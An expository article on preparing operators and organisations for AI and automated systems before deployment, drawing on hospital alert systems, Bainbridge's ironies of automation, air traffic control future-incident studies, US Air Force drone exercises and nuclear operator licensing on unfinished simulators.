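# Preparing operators and organisations for AI systems before deployment

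## Why people must be prepared before the system arrives

Preparing people for an AI system before deployment means training them, arranging their work and testing them while the system is unfinished, still changing or not yet in use. In November 2019 a Canadian hospital began a trial run of CHARTwatch, software that warns ward staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The launch was planned for March 2020. *From compute to care* reports that during the trial the developers held the first staff training sessions and removed two of the model's inputs, medications and nurses' notes, after finding problems with the database connections.

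The removal did not hurt the model's performance, but if a trainer had told the nurses that the software reads their notes, that would no longer have been true.

The nurses on that ward are *operators*, people who use, supervise or can override an automated system as part of their work. Charge nurses and bedside nurses both fit this definition. They used CHARTwatch's risk information to monitor and assign patients, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research. *Deployment* starts when a system's output can affect real work or real people. By this definition, CHARTwatch was deployed only when the first alert reached a nurse, although its developers call their trial a "silent deployment".

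A *human-AI team* is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task, such as a nurse, the doctor she telephones and the AI system whose alert prompted the call. The definition follows one that *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on military AI, takes from earlier research. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the word "supertools" because talk of teammates may mislead users about what they are getting. The academies' committee kept "team" because it implies interdependence, but denied that the word gives people and machines equal authority. The choice of word matters little for preparation, because the nurse has to learn what the system will miss in either case.

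### What automation leaves for people to do

The argument for investing in operators, even when a machine does most of the work, goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and cockpits. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder.

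Her argument about taking over control starts with studies of operators moving a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators make few actions and the output settles smoothly, while with inexperienced ones it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they often use. An operator in control also has a mental picture of what the plant is doing and is about to do, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to build it. Someone who has to act at once on an alarm lacks that picture just when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

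Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write numbers down without taking them in.

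Bainbridge argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task for a person. An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. The person cannot redo the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to check it either.

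When failures are rare, operators get almost no practice in handling them on the job, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She did not think classroom theory would be enough, because without practical exercises people understand little of it and remember less. Trainers also cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies instead of set responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that specialists use training, procedures, design and automation to control human variability, when those measures only work because people vary what they do. Training that produces identical responses may therefore remove the variability that the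 organisation kept people for.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, and some of those studies contain evidence against its argument. In one, manual control beat the autopilot on a single control loop, but the autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. Still, the core of the argument has lasted. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, discusses it alongside calls from managers, designers and regulators to remove human operators from such systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who watched automation control it. Strauch, who had retired from the US transport accident investigation board, judged that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unsolved.

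All of that concerns older automation, and it applies unevenly to AI. A ward nurse with an alerting system still examines patients all day, so she regularly uses her practical skills, and the half-hour limit on attention has little bearing on someone whose shift is full of other work. Bainbridge's impossible task applies much better. She had in mind a computer following rules that somebody had fully specified, but with machine learning there may be no such rules to consult. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns of systems that reason in ways their designers do not know, and that can struggle with data only slightly different from their training data. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and adds five ironies particular to AI, including the difficulty of understanding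 a system well enough to adapt to it.

### Knowing when to rely on it

An operator who cannot check each decision needs some idea of where the system tends to go wrong. This is part of a *mental model*, a person's working idea of what a system will do and when it will fail. For example, a nurse with a good mental model of CHARTwatch knows that it no longer uses nurses' notes, so she does not expect an alert about a concern she has recorded only there.

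*Automation bias* means following automated advice despite available evidence against it, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a nurse might pass over a patient who is visibly short of breath because no alert has come. *Calibrated reliance* means using the output only where it is likely to be right. The nurse would act on an alert based on blood results, but trust her own eyes about things on which the software has no data.

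People do not necessarily learn on their own how much to rely on a system. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators sharing work with a computer gave it most of the responsibility for assigning tasks when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. Their reliance varied with how busy they were, which is not a measure of how often the computer was right.

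According to the National Academies, a human-AI team can be expected to outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. These conditions are the committee's judgement, not an experimental result. They are demanding, and a person can hardly predict a system's behaviour without some familiarity with that particular system.

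### Training too early and training too late

The central difficulty is that trainers need a stable system to train on, but if they wait for one, they have no time left to train, and the designers have no time left to fix any problems the training reveals.

When London's ambulance service was replacing manual dispatch with a computer system (conventional software, not AI), staff did much of their training well before the planned launch on 8 January 1992. Full operation did not begin until 26 October. By then skills had decayed, and the suppliers had been changing the software throughout. Control-room staff and ambulance crews had also trained entirely separately, so neither group properly understood the other's part in making the system work.

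The system failed badly, and training does not account for all of it. Virginia Bottomley, the Health Secretary, told the House of Commons that the independent inquiry attributed the failures largely to the pace of installation (Hansard, 1993). The service knew the software had serious faults when it went live, and better-timed training would not have fixed them.

Heathrow's Terminal 5 opened on schedule in March 2008 although building work had run late, and the delay shortened the time left for preparation. RTÉ's *BA aware of Terminal 5 problems in advance* reports that Willie Walsh, chief executive of British Airways, told MPs the building delays had compromised both the testing of the baggage systems and the staff's familiarisation with the terminal. He had known of problems with the building and had discussed postponing the opening. Hundreds of flights were cancelled and thousands of bags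 were lost when the terminal opened. British Airways later conceded, in evidence quoted by The Register (2008), that it should not have absorbed the delays by cutting preparation time.

Late preparation also hides faults in the design and the tests. BAA, the airport's owner, suggested afterwards that its test baggage might have been too uniform compared with passengers' real luggage. A longer trial with ordinary bags might have revealed this in time to act on it.

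Unlike Terminal 5, an AI system may have no finished state to wait for. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where the deployment team met clinicians to explain a new alert before switching it on. The team then ran the alert only in the emergency department from November 2017 to March 2018, and used those months to refine both the model and the workflow. Anyone who had learned how the alert behaved in November might have had to relearn some of it by spring. A model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the patients or the laboratory tests change. During CHARTwatch's silent trial, its hospital moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the developers had to rescale the values before the model could use them.

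Some hospitals have trained staff after an AI system was built but before it could affect patients. Developers of a tool for predicting which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate began running it on 25 November 2020 without showing clinicians its predictions. They then made it visible in five emergency departments, one after another, between 8 December 2020 and 23 February 2021. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* reports that before each department could see the tool, every emergency clinician there received live training on what the model predicted, which data it used and how well it performed. The hidden period lasted about two weeks at the first site and about three months at the last, which left time for the training.

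Other parts of the preparation can start sooner because they depend less on the model's exact behaviour. At Duke University Hospital, clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow for Sepsis Watch, a system that predicts sepsis, while the model was being developed, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The first live version used a simplified model. A nurse's knowledge of whom to call about a high-risk patient would still apply after such a change, but detailed expectations about the model's errors might not. This fits Bainbridge's preference for general strategies and suggests teaching roles and fallbacks early and the system's particular weaknesses late.

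There is little evidence for any such timetable. These hospital accounts describe how the teams prepared, but they don't compare staff who trained early with staff who trained late. The London and Heathrow disasters each had several causes. Together, these cases make both risks believable, but they don't show how many weeks before launch it is best to train staff.

### Three meanings of readiness

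"Ready" can mean that the technology works, that the individual can use it, or that the organisation can support it and stop it. A project can be ready in one sense but not the others, and a date on a plan does not show which sense the planners meant.

The National Academies describe a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The system was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests, which is how most developers measure readiness. But it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions that the researchers discovered only in the field.

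Individual readiness means what a particular person can do with the system under working conditions. In the London control room, trainer and trainee both signed to confirm that the trainee had reached the agreed level of competence, but the training was often inconsistent and the software kept changing after they had signed. Readiness also depends on workload, because a nurse who can handle four alerts an hour might not cope with forty, even with the same training. Duke's team agreed on four high-risk alerts an hour as the ideal maximum for one nurse, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. A 2021 standard grades this human side of a technology's maturity on nine human readiness levels.

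Organisations can fail even where individuals are competent. Sepsis Watch needed its response nurses to work closely with emergency doctors, but the two groups had previously had little contact. Training on the software would not have fixed that, so Duke's preparations for launch had to address the relationship, with support from senior leaders. UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008) recounts that the airport's owner and the airline thought of holding joint operations meetings only after problems had begun.

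Stopping a system also takes preparation. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can simply shut down from those that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Ambulance dispatch is the second kind, because the calls keep coming. Yet London's dispatch system went live without paper backup, and nobody had tested the switch to the second file server. Hiding an alert on a hospital ward is technically much simpler, but the hospital still needs someone with the authority to order it and staff who can find deteriorating patients without the alert.

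An organisation preparing people for an AI system first works out what the future job will require, which means studying work that does not yet exist. It builds a simulator, teaches people what they can learn from documentation, and lets them practise with the AI, including its errors. Meanwhile, it prepares the teams and managers around them. Then it tests people and AI together, judges whether they are ready, and releases the system in stages, retraining people as the system changes.

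## Working out what the future job will require

Trainers preparing staff for a system nobody uses yet have to work from someone's picture of the future job, usually the designers'. In 2000 the human factors researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described the common faults in such pictures, a difficulty known as the *envisioned world problem*. Miller and Feigh (2019) restate the four faults in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*: the pictures are plural, underspecified, ungrounded and overconfident.

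*Plural* means that people have several different ideas of the future job at the same time. Under "free flight", an American plan of the 1990s, pilots would choose their own course, altitude and speed, and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, describe two jobs this could mean for controllers. A controller might act whenever two aircraft seemed likely to come too close, or only when the crews seemed to be handling the conflict badly. Judging how well crews are handling a conflict takes different skills from spotting one, so a trainer would need to know which job to prepare controllers for.

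An *underspecified* picture of a future job leaves out much of what the job would involve. Under the free-flight plan, controllers would take over when traffic grew too dense, when manoeuvres became dangerous, or when other conditions compromised safety. That last category could cover almost anything, and a controller on shift would have to decide what belonged in it.

Planners form an *ungrounded* picture of the future job when they ignore or contradict existing research. For example, planners expected controllers who supervised from a distance to have less routine work, although a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands had already described supervisors of newly automated plant who could see little of the process. These supervisors did not know how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections, and they often left faults to escalate.

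*Overconfident* advocates expect only the consequences they predicted. The move from paper to electronic medical records, for example, caused unintended problems. Miller and Feigh mention longer data entry, interrupted conversations with patients, information overload and worse clinical documentation.

### Starting from the present job

Miller and Feigh recommend analysing the work before building the technology, because many constraints on today's job will outlast today's technology. Radio signals between Earth and a crew on Mars will take minutes to arrive whatever software the crew uses, and a night nurse will still be unable to watch two rooms at once. Many projects instead build and install the technology first, leave staff to improvise around its shortcomings, then revise it, repeating the cycle until the system fits the work or the money runs out. Miller and Feigh support their recommendation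 with reasoning and a worked example from spaceflight, but they do not compare projects that tried each approach.

Analysts therefore begin by recording how people do the job now. They use *hierarchical task analysis* to break a goal, such as finding deteriorating patients, into tasks and then into steps, noting what information each step needs. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) bases a method for aviation on this technique. The EU-funded project wrote the method for teams without human factors expertise and aimed for 80% of the results at 20% of the cost. The method is mainly for changes to existing systems, and the project warned that entirely new systems might need a modified version.

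The analysts have to watch people work as well as read the procedures, because staff use workarounds that aren't written down. Suppose the nurses on a ward write vital signs on paper and type them in an hour later, when a computer is free. That may do little harm today, but an AI alert that depends on the typed values would come an hour late. This step should produce a list of tasks, with the information, timing and workarounds for each.

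A redesign of operator workstations on AWACS, an airborne air defence platform, suggests what a task analysis can achieve, although the software was conventional. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) report in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* that the analysis found 40 problems with the existing interface, including poor displays and unnecessary demands on memory. After about five hours learning the redesigned version, operators performed notably better than on the old one, which they had used for hundreds of hours. The evaluation compared 18 operators' results with archived ones, so something other than the redesign may explain part of the gain.

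Next, the team lists the job's functions and marks whether the AI will take each one, share it or leave it to people. *The ironies of human factors* traces one way of doing this to a 1951 report by Paul Fitts, which led to lists of what people and machines each do better. Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale makes finer distinctions. At the lowest level the machine gives no help, at the fifth it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at the tenth it decides everything and ignores the person. Dekker and Woods object that the scale does not explain how a person decides when to intervene. For every shared function, the team should therefore write down what evidence would make somebody intervene and what that person could then do.

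If nobody has decided who will do what, the team can work downwards from the purposes of the job. *Envisaging the Future Air Traffic Management System* (2011) does this for a whole profession, moving from the system's purposes to its functions and then to the people or machines that might perform them. This gives the team a provisional division of work that it can test.

It tests that division with scenarios covering an ordinary shift, a handover and a failure. Each scenario is a short script with a starting situation, an event and the information each person would have. A failure scenario that covers only a software crash is too narrow. For a NASA study that Lee co-wrote, 12 retired controllers described what had degraded air traffic control in their experience, including technical faults, the environment, the controllers themselves and combinations of these. On a ward, the scenario might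 be a network fault on a night when two nurses are off sick. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend a *premortem*, a discussion of less than an hour in which the development team lists reasons the project might fail.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend involving expert operators, specialists in human factors or human-computer interaction, cognitive or social scientists, and somebody trained in psychological research methods. They also want the mental demands of the work analysed before the project starts, because developers otherwise design around a limited idea of the work. Operators who take part from the beginning will know the system well by the end, and the group thinks they will make the best trainers. These recommendations come from long experience, not from a trial. A ward would also need a doctor who will receive the calls, a nurse who works nights and a developer who knows exactly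 which data reach the model.

### Working through future incidents

In a *future-incident study*, researchers script a failure or near miss that could happen if the planned system existed, and ask practitioners to resolve it under the planned rules. Dekker and Woods did this for free flight before fuller specifications were available, because a design becomes harder to influence as development goes on.

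The researchers recruited four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot, and prepared them with mock pages from future handbooks. The group sat in front of a static picture of a future radar screen and received a briefing like the one a controller gets at the start of a shift. In the incident they were then given, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude where two streams of traffic crossed, just after announcing a climb. The participants had to solve the problem together, marking up the picture and arguing aloud while a camera recorded them. Other practitioners had helped the researchers invent the incidents and took no part in solving them.

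The group could not establish the silent aircraft's altitude or agree on where it would go. One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming traffic, but the others objected that this would cause a scramble. If every crew had to announce its moves in advance, a busy controller would get too many messages to handle. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave them among others that were still choosing their own paths, which might make a collision more likely. Even a general warning was hard to word when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming crews would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own displays.

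The controllers never agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how much authority to take from the crews. Each choice constrained the others. Acting early meant restricting many aircraft on thin evidence, while waiting brought better evidence but left time to instruct only a few. Dekker and Woods concluded that this dilemma came from the role itself, and that neither training nor experience could remove it. They did not expect automatic alarms to solve it either, because designers typically set them to go off too early or too late. They wanted the machine to display its increasing difficulty continuously, so that a controller could investigate before having to take over.

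An exercise with six people and a still picture cannot show how often working controllers would face this trap. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many possibilities as it could. Time pressure might have made the problem harder, but a live display might have supplied evidence that the group lacked. The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about training, because nobody practised the new role for long enough to improve. However, other incidents in the series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same conflict between the choices.

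The method found problems early and also produced a possible remedy. In one incident, controllers suggested that telling all aircraft which airspace to avoid would be easier than directing each one, and would be enough. A future system would therefore need a way to send that message.

The method suits AI even though free flight did not involve machine learning, because researchers do not have to guess which errors a particular model will make. Dekker and Woods chose events that could happen in air traffic control whatever technology was in use. A hospital could likewise use a missing blood result or a network outage.

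### The Experimental Operations Unit

Once a prototype exists, practitioners can actually do part of the future job. The US Air Force has an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to develop ways of using its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. These are semi-autonomous uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters.

In April 2026 the unit's members ran an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California with the YFQ-44A, one of two prototype types. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* stresses that operators, not just engineers or test pilots, handled the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force, in *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), said the purpose was to run operator-driven experiments earlier, to inform tactics and procedures.

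The unit took both types of prototype to Creech Air Force Base in July, according to UK Defence Journal's *New American combat drones armed and flown in desert*. Airmen there serviced, refuelled and relaunched the YFQ-44A, loaded it with inert missiles and assessed what equipment and support it would need at remote bases, as Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports. Much of that is ground crew's work, which is easy to overlook if you picture the future job as a fighter pilot directing drones. The unit also worked with another uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which flew with an F-15EX fighter during the Valiant Shield exercise, according to D'Urso's *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (2026).

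Its next step is a larger exercise, Emerald Flag. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 15 September that the aircraft would operate there with crewed aircraft on a scale the unit had not yet tried. Two of each prototype have since arrived in Florida, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, which relays a report by The War Zone.

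MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* quotes the unit's commander on the need to learn and adapt quickly, and the Air Force's chief of staff on the value of the lessons from Creech. But neither MeriTalk nor Military Embedded Systems reports what those lessons were, how many aircraft one person could supervise or what training the airmen needed. The unit is therefore a good example of how to organise such learning, but not yet evidence that the learning produces better-prepared operators.

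The timing of the unit's work also limits what it can change. UA.News reports that the Air Force has already ordered production batches of both types of aircraft. The unit can still shape tactics and training for them. According to Defense Daily's *Experimental Operations Unit Flights To Spur CCA Increment 2 Requirements*, an acquisition official said in February that the unit's flights would also lead to requirements for the programme's second increment. A future-incident study needs no aircraft and can start years earlier, when changing the design costs less, but the Air Force would probably learn little from it about how long refuelling takes.

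### From difficulties to training needs

A *training needs analysis* compares what the future tasks require with what staff can already do. The team takes each difficulty that the scenarios exposed and asks what would remove it. If nurses do not know which data the alert uses, the hospital can teach them. If they know what to say to a sceptical doctor but say it badly, they need practice. If one nurse receives more alerts than she can answer, the hospital needs more staff or fewer alerts, and more training will not help. If Dekker and Woods were right about the controllers' dilemma, training could not have solved that either, and it was a problem for the designers to solve.

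The team also has to check how much training time operators will really have. Hoffman and colleagues report that one interviewee would not use an AI system he could not understand within ten attempts. Training needs that exceed the available time should also go back to the designers.

The table below works through five tasks on a ward that is about to start using an alert system like CHARTwatch. The imagined system uses vital signs and laboratory results but not nurses' notes. A real analysis would start by observing the ward.

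| Present task | What changes | What staff must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recording vital signs | The alert depends on the typed values, so late entry delays it | Which entries the alert uses, how promptly to make them, and that it does not use written notes |
| Deciding which patient to see first | The charge nurse has to weigh alerts against her own ranking of the patients | What the alert predicts, over what period, and which patients it tends to miss |
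| Noticing decline when no alert has come | Staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance | To act on what they see at the bedside, with practice on cases the alert missed |
| Calling the doctor | The nurse may have a high-risk alert but no obvious symptom to report | How to report the alert together with her own findings, and whom to call if the doctor disagrees |
| Handing over at the end of a shift | Unresolved alerts become something else to pass on | How to state which alerts are open, who has examined the patient and when to look again |

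A course alone will not meet the need listed in the row on calling the doctor, because the doctor has to learn the same routine. The need in the row on vital signs may call for more computers at the bedside. A table like this is useful partly because it shows managers which needs training alone cannot meet.

A ward alert is also a threshold alarm of the kind that Dekker and Woods criticised. With a low threshold, it sounds before there is much to see, and with a high one it may leave too little time to help. The nurse has an easier choice than the controller, since checking a patient takes a few minutes and disrupts little else. But if she acts early and the patient stays well, she cannot tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was wrong, a problem Dekker and Woods also identified. Staff will need case reviews to learn how far to rely on the alert, because what they see on their own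 shifts will be an unreliable guide.

The easiest mistake in an analysis is to assume that the AI removes a task and leaves the rest of the job unchanged. SafeTeam calls this assumption by its established name, the *substitution myth*. Suppose a hospital halves the number of observation rounds because the alert now monitors the patients. This saves hours on rounds, but the alert then has half as many sets of vital signs to work from, and nurses have fewer chances to notice a decline themselves.

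Working through a future incident could expose that mistake before the hospital changed any rota. The team could ask two nurses and a doctor when the alert would appear for a patient who starts to deteriorate just after a round. To answer, they would have to work out who would take the next readings.

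## Building a simulator for a system that is not finished

Nurses cannot practise with an alert that does not exist yet, so somebody has to build a stand-in. A *simulator*, in the broad sense, is anything that lets operators do part of the future job without affecting real patients, passengers or machinery. It can be a set of cards or a complete copy of a control room. It makes sense to start with the simplest, because rewriting a card takes a minute and rebuilding a control room takes months.

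*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator matches the real system in appearance, behaviour and demands on the operator. *Physical fidelity* is the match in appearance. American nuclear inspectors judge it by comparing the location of panels, instruments, controls and labels with those in the real control room, according to *Charter*, a staff review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Functional fidelity* is the match in behaviour, for example whether a simulated alert responds to low blood pressure as the real one would. *Psychological fidelity* is the match in demands, meaning the operator must notice, remember and decide the same things under similar pressure.

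A simulator can have high fidelity of one kind and low fidelity of another. Suppose a nurse practises in a quiet office with a perfect copy of the alert screen and one imaginary patient. The work is nothing like a night shift. Having a colleague read out alerts while she handles six paper patients and a ringing phone may come closer to the real job. The office version is better for learning which button acknowledges an alert, and the paper version is better for learning which patient to leave waiting. The choice of how much fidelity to build, and of which kind, should therefore be based on the training needs analysis.

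### From paper to an early model

In a *paper walk-through*, staff talk through a scenario using sketches or printed screens, while a facilitator announces what the system does. Dekker and Woods used this method in their future-incident study. A walk-through can teach people their roles and reveal missing information and unclear authority. It cannot show whether a busy nurse would notice an alert, because the facilitator points it out to her. It also doesn't show how long anything takes. Once new scenarios stop revealing new problems and the remaining disagreements are about what people would really do, further walk-throughs won't resolve them.

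A *Wizard of Oz test* is a trial in which a hidden person produces the behaviour of an AI system that does not yet exist. On a mock ward, a doctor in the next room might watch the invented patients' records and send alerts to the phone of a nurse who believes that software is sending them. The team can change the alerts' wording or threshold between sessions without programming. The method is especially useful for an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language, because the team cannot script replies before it knows the questions.

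The weakness of a Wizard of Oz test is that a person, the "wizard", plays the part of the software. A doctor in that role will understand a badly phrased question and won't make the mistakes that software makes, so the test can make the future product look better than it will be. The wizard therefore needs written rules that restrict her to the data the software will have, fix the delay before each reply and tell her when to give a wrong answer. If she keeps needing information that the software won't receive, the team has found a gap in the design. Participants should agree beforehand to have something withheld from them, and be told afterwards what it was. The team can move on when the wizard's replies have become regular enough to write down, but even successful sessions are not evidence that anyone can build the AI.

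With *scripted output*, the team prepares the cases in advance and fixes what the simulated AI will say about each, including some deliberate errors. Because every trainee gets the same cases and the instructors know the right answers, they can measure calibrated reliance. Suppose a trainee follows 19 of 20 correct outputs and also 4 of 5 wrong ones. She scores well overall, but only because most of the outputs were correct, and she can hardly tell good advice from bad. However, a script contains only the errors that somebody thought of, and it doesn't adapt if the trainee does something unexpected, such as repeating a blood test. Scripted output is no longer enough when the trainee's actions need to change what happens next, or when a prototype starts making errors of its own.

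The team can then put an early model in a simulated workplace, with invented patients, colleagues who interrupt and a phone that rings. Staff see the model's own mistakes, including ones nobody imagined, along with slow connections and missing data. But the model will change, as CHARTwatch did when it lost the nurses' notes, so trainers should record which version produced each result. They should also keep some planted errors, since a rare failure may not occur during the session.

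A *full-scope simulator* reproduces the whole workplace, with every control that operators use and a working model of the process behind it. Whole crews can rehearse emergencies and take exams on it. It is expensive and slow to change, so it makes sense only when emergencies are too dangerous to rehearse on the real system and the design is fairly settled. A nuclear plant can't safely rehearse emergencies on a working reactor, but a hospital may never need a full-scope simulator, because it can connect a test copy of its records system to an empty ward.

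### Errors, delays and variability

If the simulated alert is always right, nurses learn to follow it without looking at the patient. The trainers have then taught automation bias.

If alerts appear at once in the simulator but late data entry delays them on the ward, staff will learn to wait for a warning that comes too late. An AI assistant based on a language model may summarise the same record differently on two occasions, but operators who have trained only on a simulator with one fixed answer per patient have had no reason to check a summary against the record.

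A simulator's errors need to follow a realistic pattern. A real model tends to fail on particular kinds of case, such as patients whose blood results are missing, and a good mental model of it consists largely of knowing which kinds. If the errors were random, staff would learn that nothing predicts a mistake. The errors also need to be hard to spot, because a language model's mistakes are often fluent and plausible, and staff who trained on obvious errors would learn to look for nonsense.

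The error rate is the hardest thing to get right. If a system is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases, independently, the chance that a trainee meets at least one error in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one error in 200 cases and a session of 40 cases, the chance is about 18%. About four in five trainees would finish without seeing the system fail, and might reasonably conclude that it doesn't. But if the trainers raise the rate to one in five, trainees may leave with far too little trust in the system. One solution is to run some sessions with many errors, so that trainees can practise spotting them, and others at the expected rate, and to tell trainees what that rate is.

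### Examining operators before the control room was settled

In the mid-2010s, American utilities were building four Westinghouse AP1000 nuclear reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. A plant needs licensed operators before it loads fuel, so candidates had to take their examinations during construction. Like organisations preparing for an AI system before deployment, these utilities had to prepare people on a design that was still changing.

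The examination has a written part and an operating test. In the operating test, examiners run simulated normal, abnormal and emergency events, set individual tasks, and test a sample of the 13 abilities listed in the regulations. Each candidate must also carry out at least five significant control manipulations, which change the nuclear reaction, on the plant itself or a *plant-referenced simulator*. This kind of simulator models one particular plant's control room consoles and the systems operators control from there, and lets them use that plant's procedures.

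Vogtle had two full-scope simulators, but neither qualified. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* explains that they already modelled the core physics, heat transfer and electrical systems, but the designs of the real consoles and operating stations were incomplete. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* attributes this to the utility's choice of licence, which did not require a finished control room design. The simulator rules also dated from a time when utilities built the plant before the simulator. Vendors now build simulators early and use them to develop the design.

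The key step in finalising the consoles was integrated system validation, a test before operation of how well the equipment, software and trained people performed together. The utilities expected it to start in October 2014 and finish by the end of the year. NRC inspectors would visit in February 2015, and the first examinations at V.C. Summer would begin in May.

The validation showed that the AP1000's alarm system presented so many alarms in abnormal conditions that managing them took more work than the designers wanted. The system can receive thousands of inputs from plant equipment, and unless designers rank, filter or suppress the alarms, operators may not get the information they need most. Westinghouse updated the simulators to reduce the workload.

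The NRC treats a finding like this as a *human engineering discrepancy*, a feature of the design that could contribute to human error. A simulator label that doesn't match the plant is a different kind of problem, and only the simulator has to be corrected. Fixing the alarms meant changing the plant's design as well. Westinghouse could deal with other discrepancies through procedures or training, and it would leave some alone because the proposed fix would have caused worse problems.

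The simulators could not qualify until the validation was complete, so the utilities asked permission to examine candidates on them before then. V.C. Summer's owner applied on 16 January 2015. The NRC suspended its review on 2 July because some items needed correction or further explanation. Vogtle's operator applied that September, sent extra information three times and received approval on 25 March 2016. V.C. Summer's owner applied again in April and received approval on 29 July, about 14 months after its first examinations should have begun.

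The law required only that a substitute simulator be "suitable" for the operating test, so the staff had to work out what that meant. Using parts of the nuclear industry's simulator standard, ANS 3.5, they concluded that Vogtle's simulator would respond as the plant should during a representative test, that it could run enough different tests (at least thousands) to keep examinations unpredictable, and that its remaining faults would not harm an examination. The NRC review then generalised the Vogtle criteria and recommended them for future plants.

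| What the utility describes | What NRC staff check | What they may still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Components of the simulator | It has the controls, displays and alarms that operators need for normal running and malfunctions, and the simulated systems affect one another | A missing control, if it does not affect the operators' actions and the tests stay representative and unpredictable |
| Performance tests and results | The results meet the industry standard, and the utility has found and fixed or justified any deviations | A remaining deviation, if it neither prevents a representative test nor affects the operators' actions |
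| Examination security | The procedures follow NRC guidance | No exception given |

The control manipulations raised another difficulty because a plant-referenced simulator used for them must reproduce the reactor's most recent fuel load, and these reactors had never been fuelled. The NRC granted an exemption so that candidates could use a simulator that modelled the predicted behaviour of the first core. Its staff reasoned that experience with other cores had shown that such predictions were accurate, and that tests had shown that the simulator matched them.

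Drawing on Vogtle's experience, the NRC review found that candidates could wait several years between passing the examination and running a reactor, and that the design could keep changing during that time. No rule required utilities to keep training candidates while they waited, and the review recommended starting such training within three months of the first examination. Vogtle's Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023. V.C. Summer's owners had abandoned their two reactors in 2017.

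NRC staff concluded in the review that a simulator may be good enough for examinations before validation is complete, provided that it matches the current design and the utility controls later changes and trains people on them. This is a sensible rule for AI projects too, but the staff were judging a decision the NRC had already made, and the review does not compare how operators examined on provisional and finished simulators later performed. The staff also thought there must be a point at which a simulator differs too much from the future plant to be useful, but they did not say where that point is.

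### The nuclear rules in 2026

The NRC has been trying to change the rules for some years. Dorman (2022), in *Alignment of Licensing Processes and Lessons Learned from New Reactor Licensing*, asked the commissioners to approve publication of a proposed rule. According to the NRC, the rule would have let a utility declare a plant-referenced simulator before finishing construction.

By February 2026 the agency was revising its operator licensing rules under a broader title and expected to publish a proposal in April, according to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). In May, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the proposal for 10 July 2026 instead, and the final rule for 31 March 2027. Neither document describes how the revision would treat simulators. On that timetable, a utility building a reactor in autumn 2026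 should still expect to need an exemption like Vogtle's for a predicted core. It can avoid the trouble over consoles by finishing the control room design before it needs the simulator.

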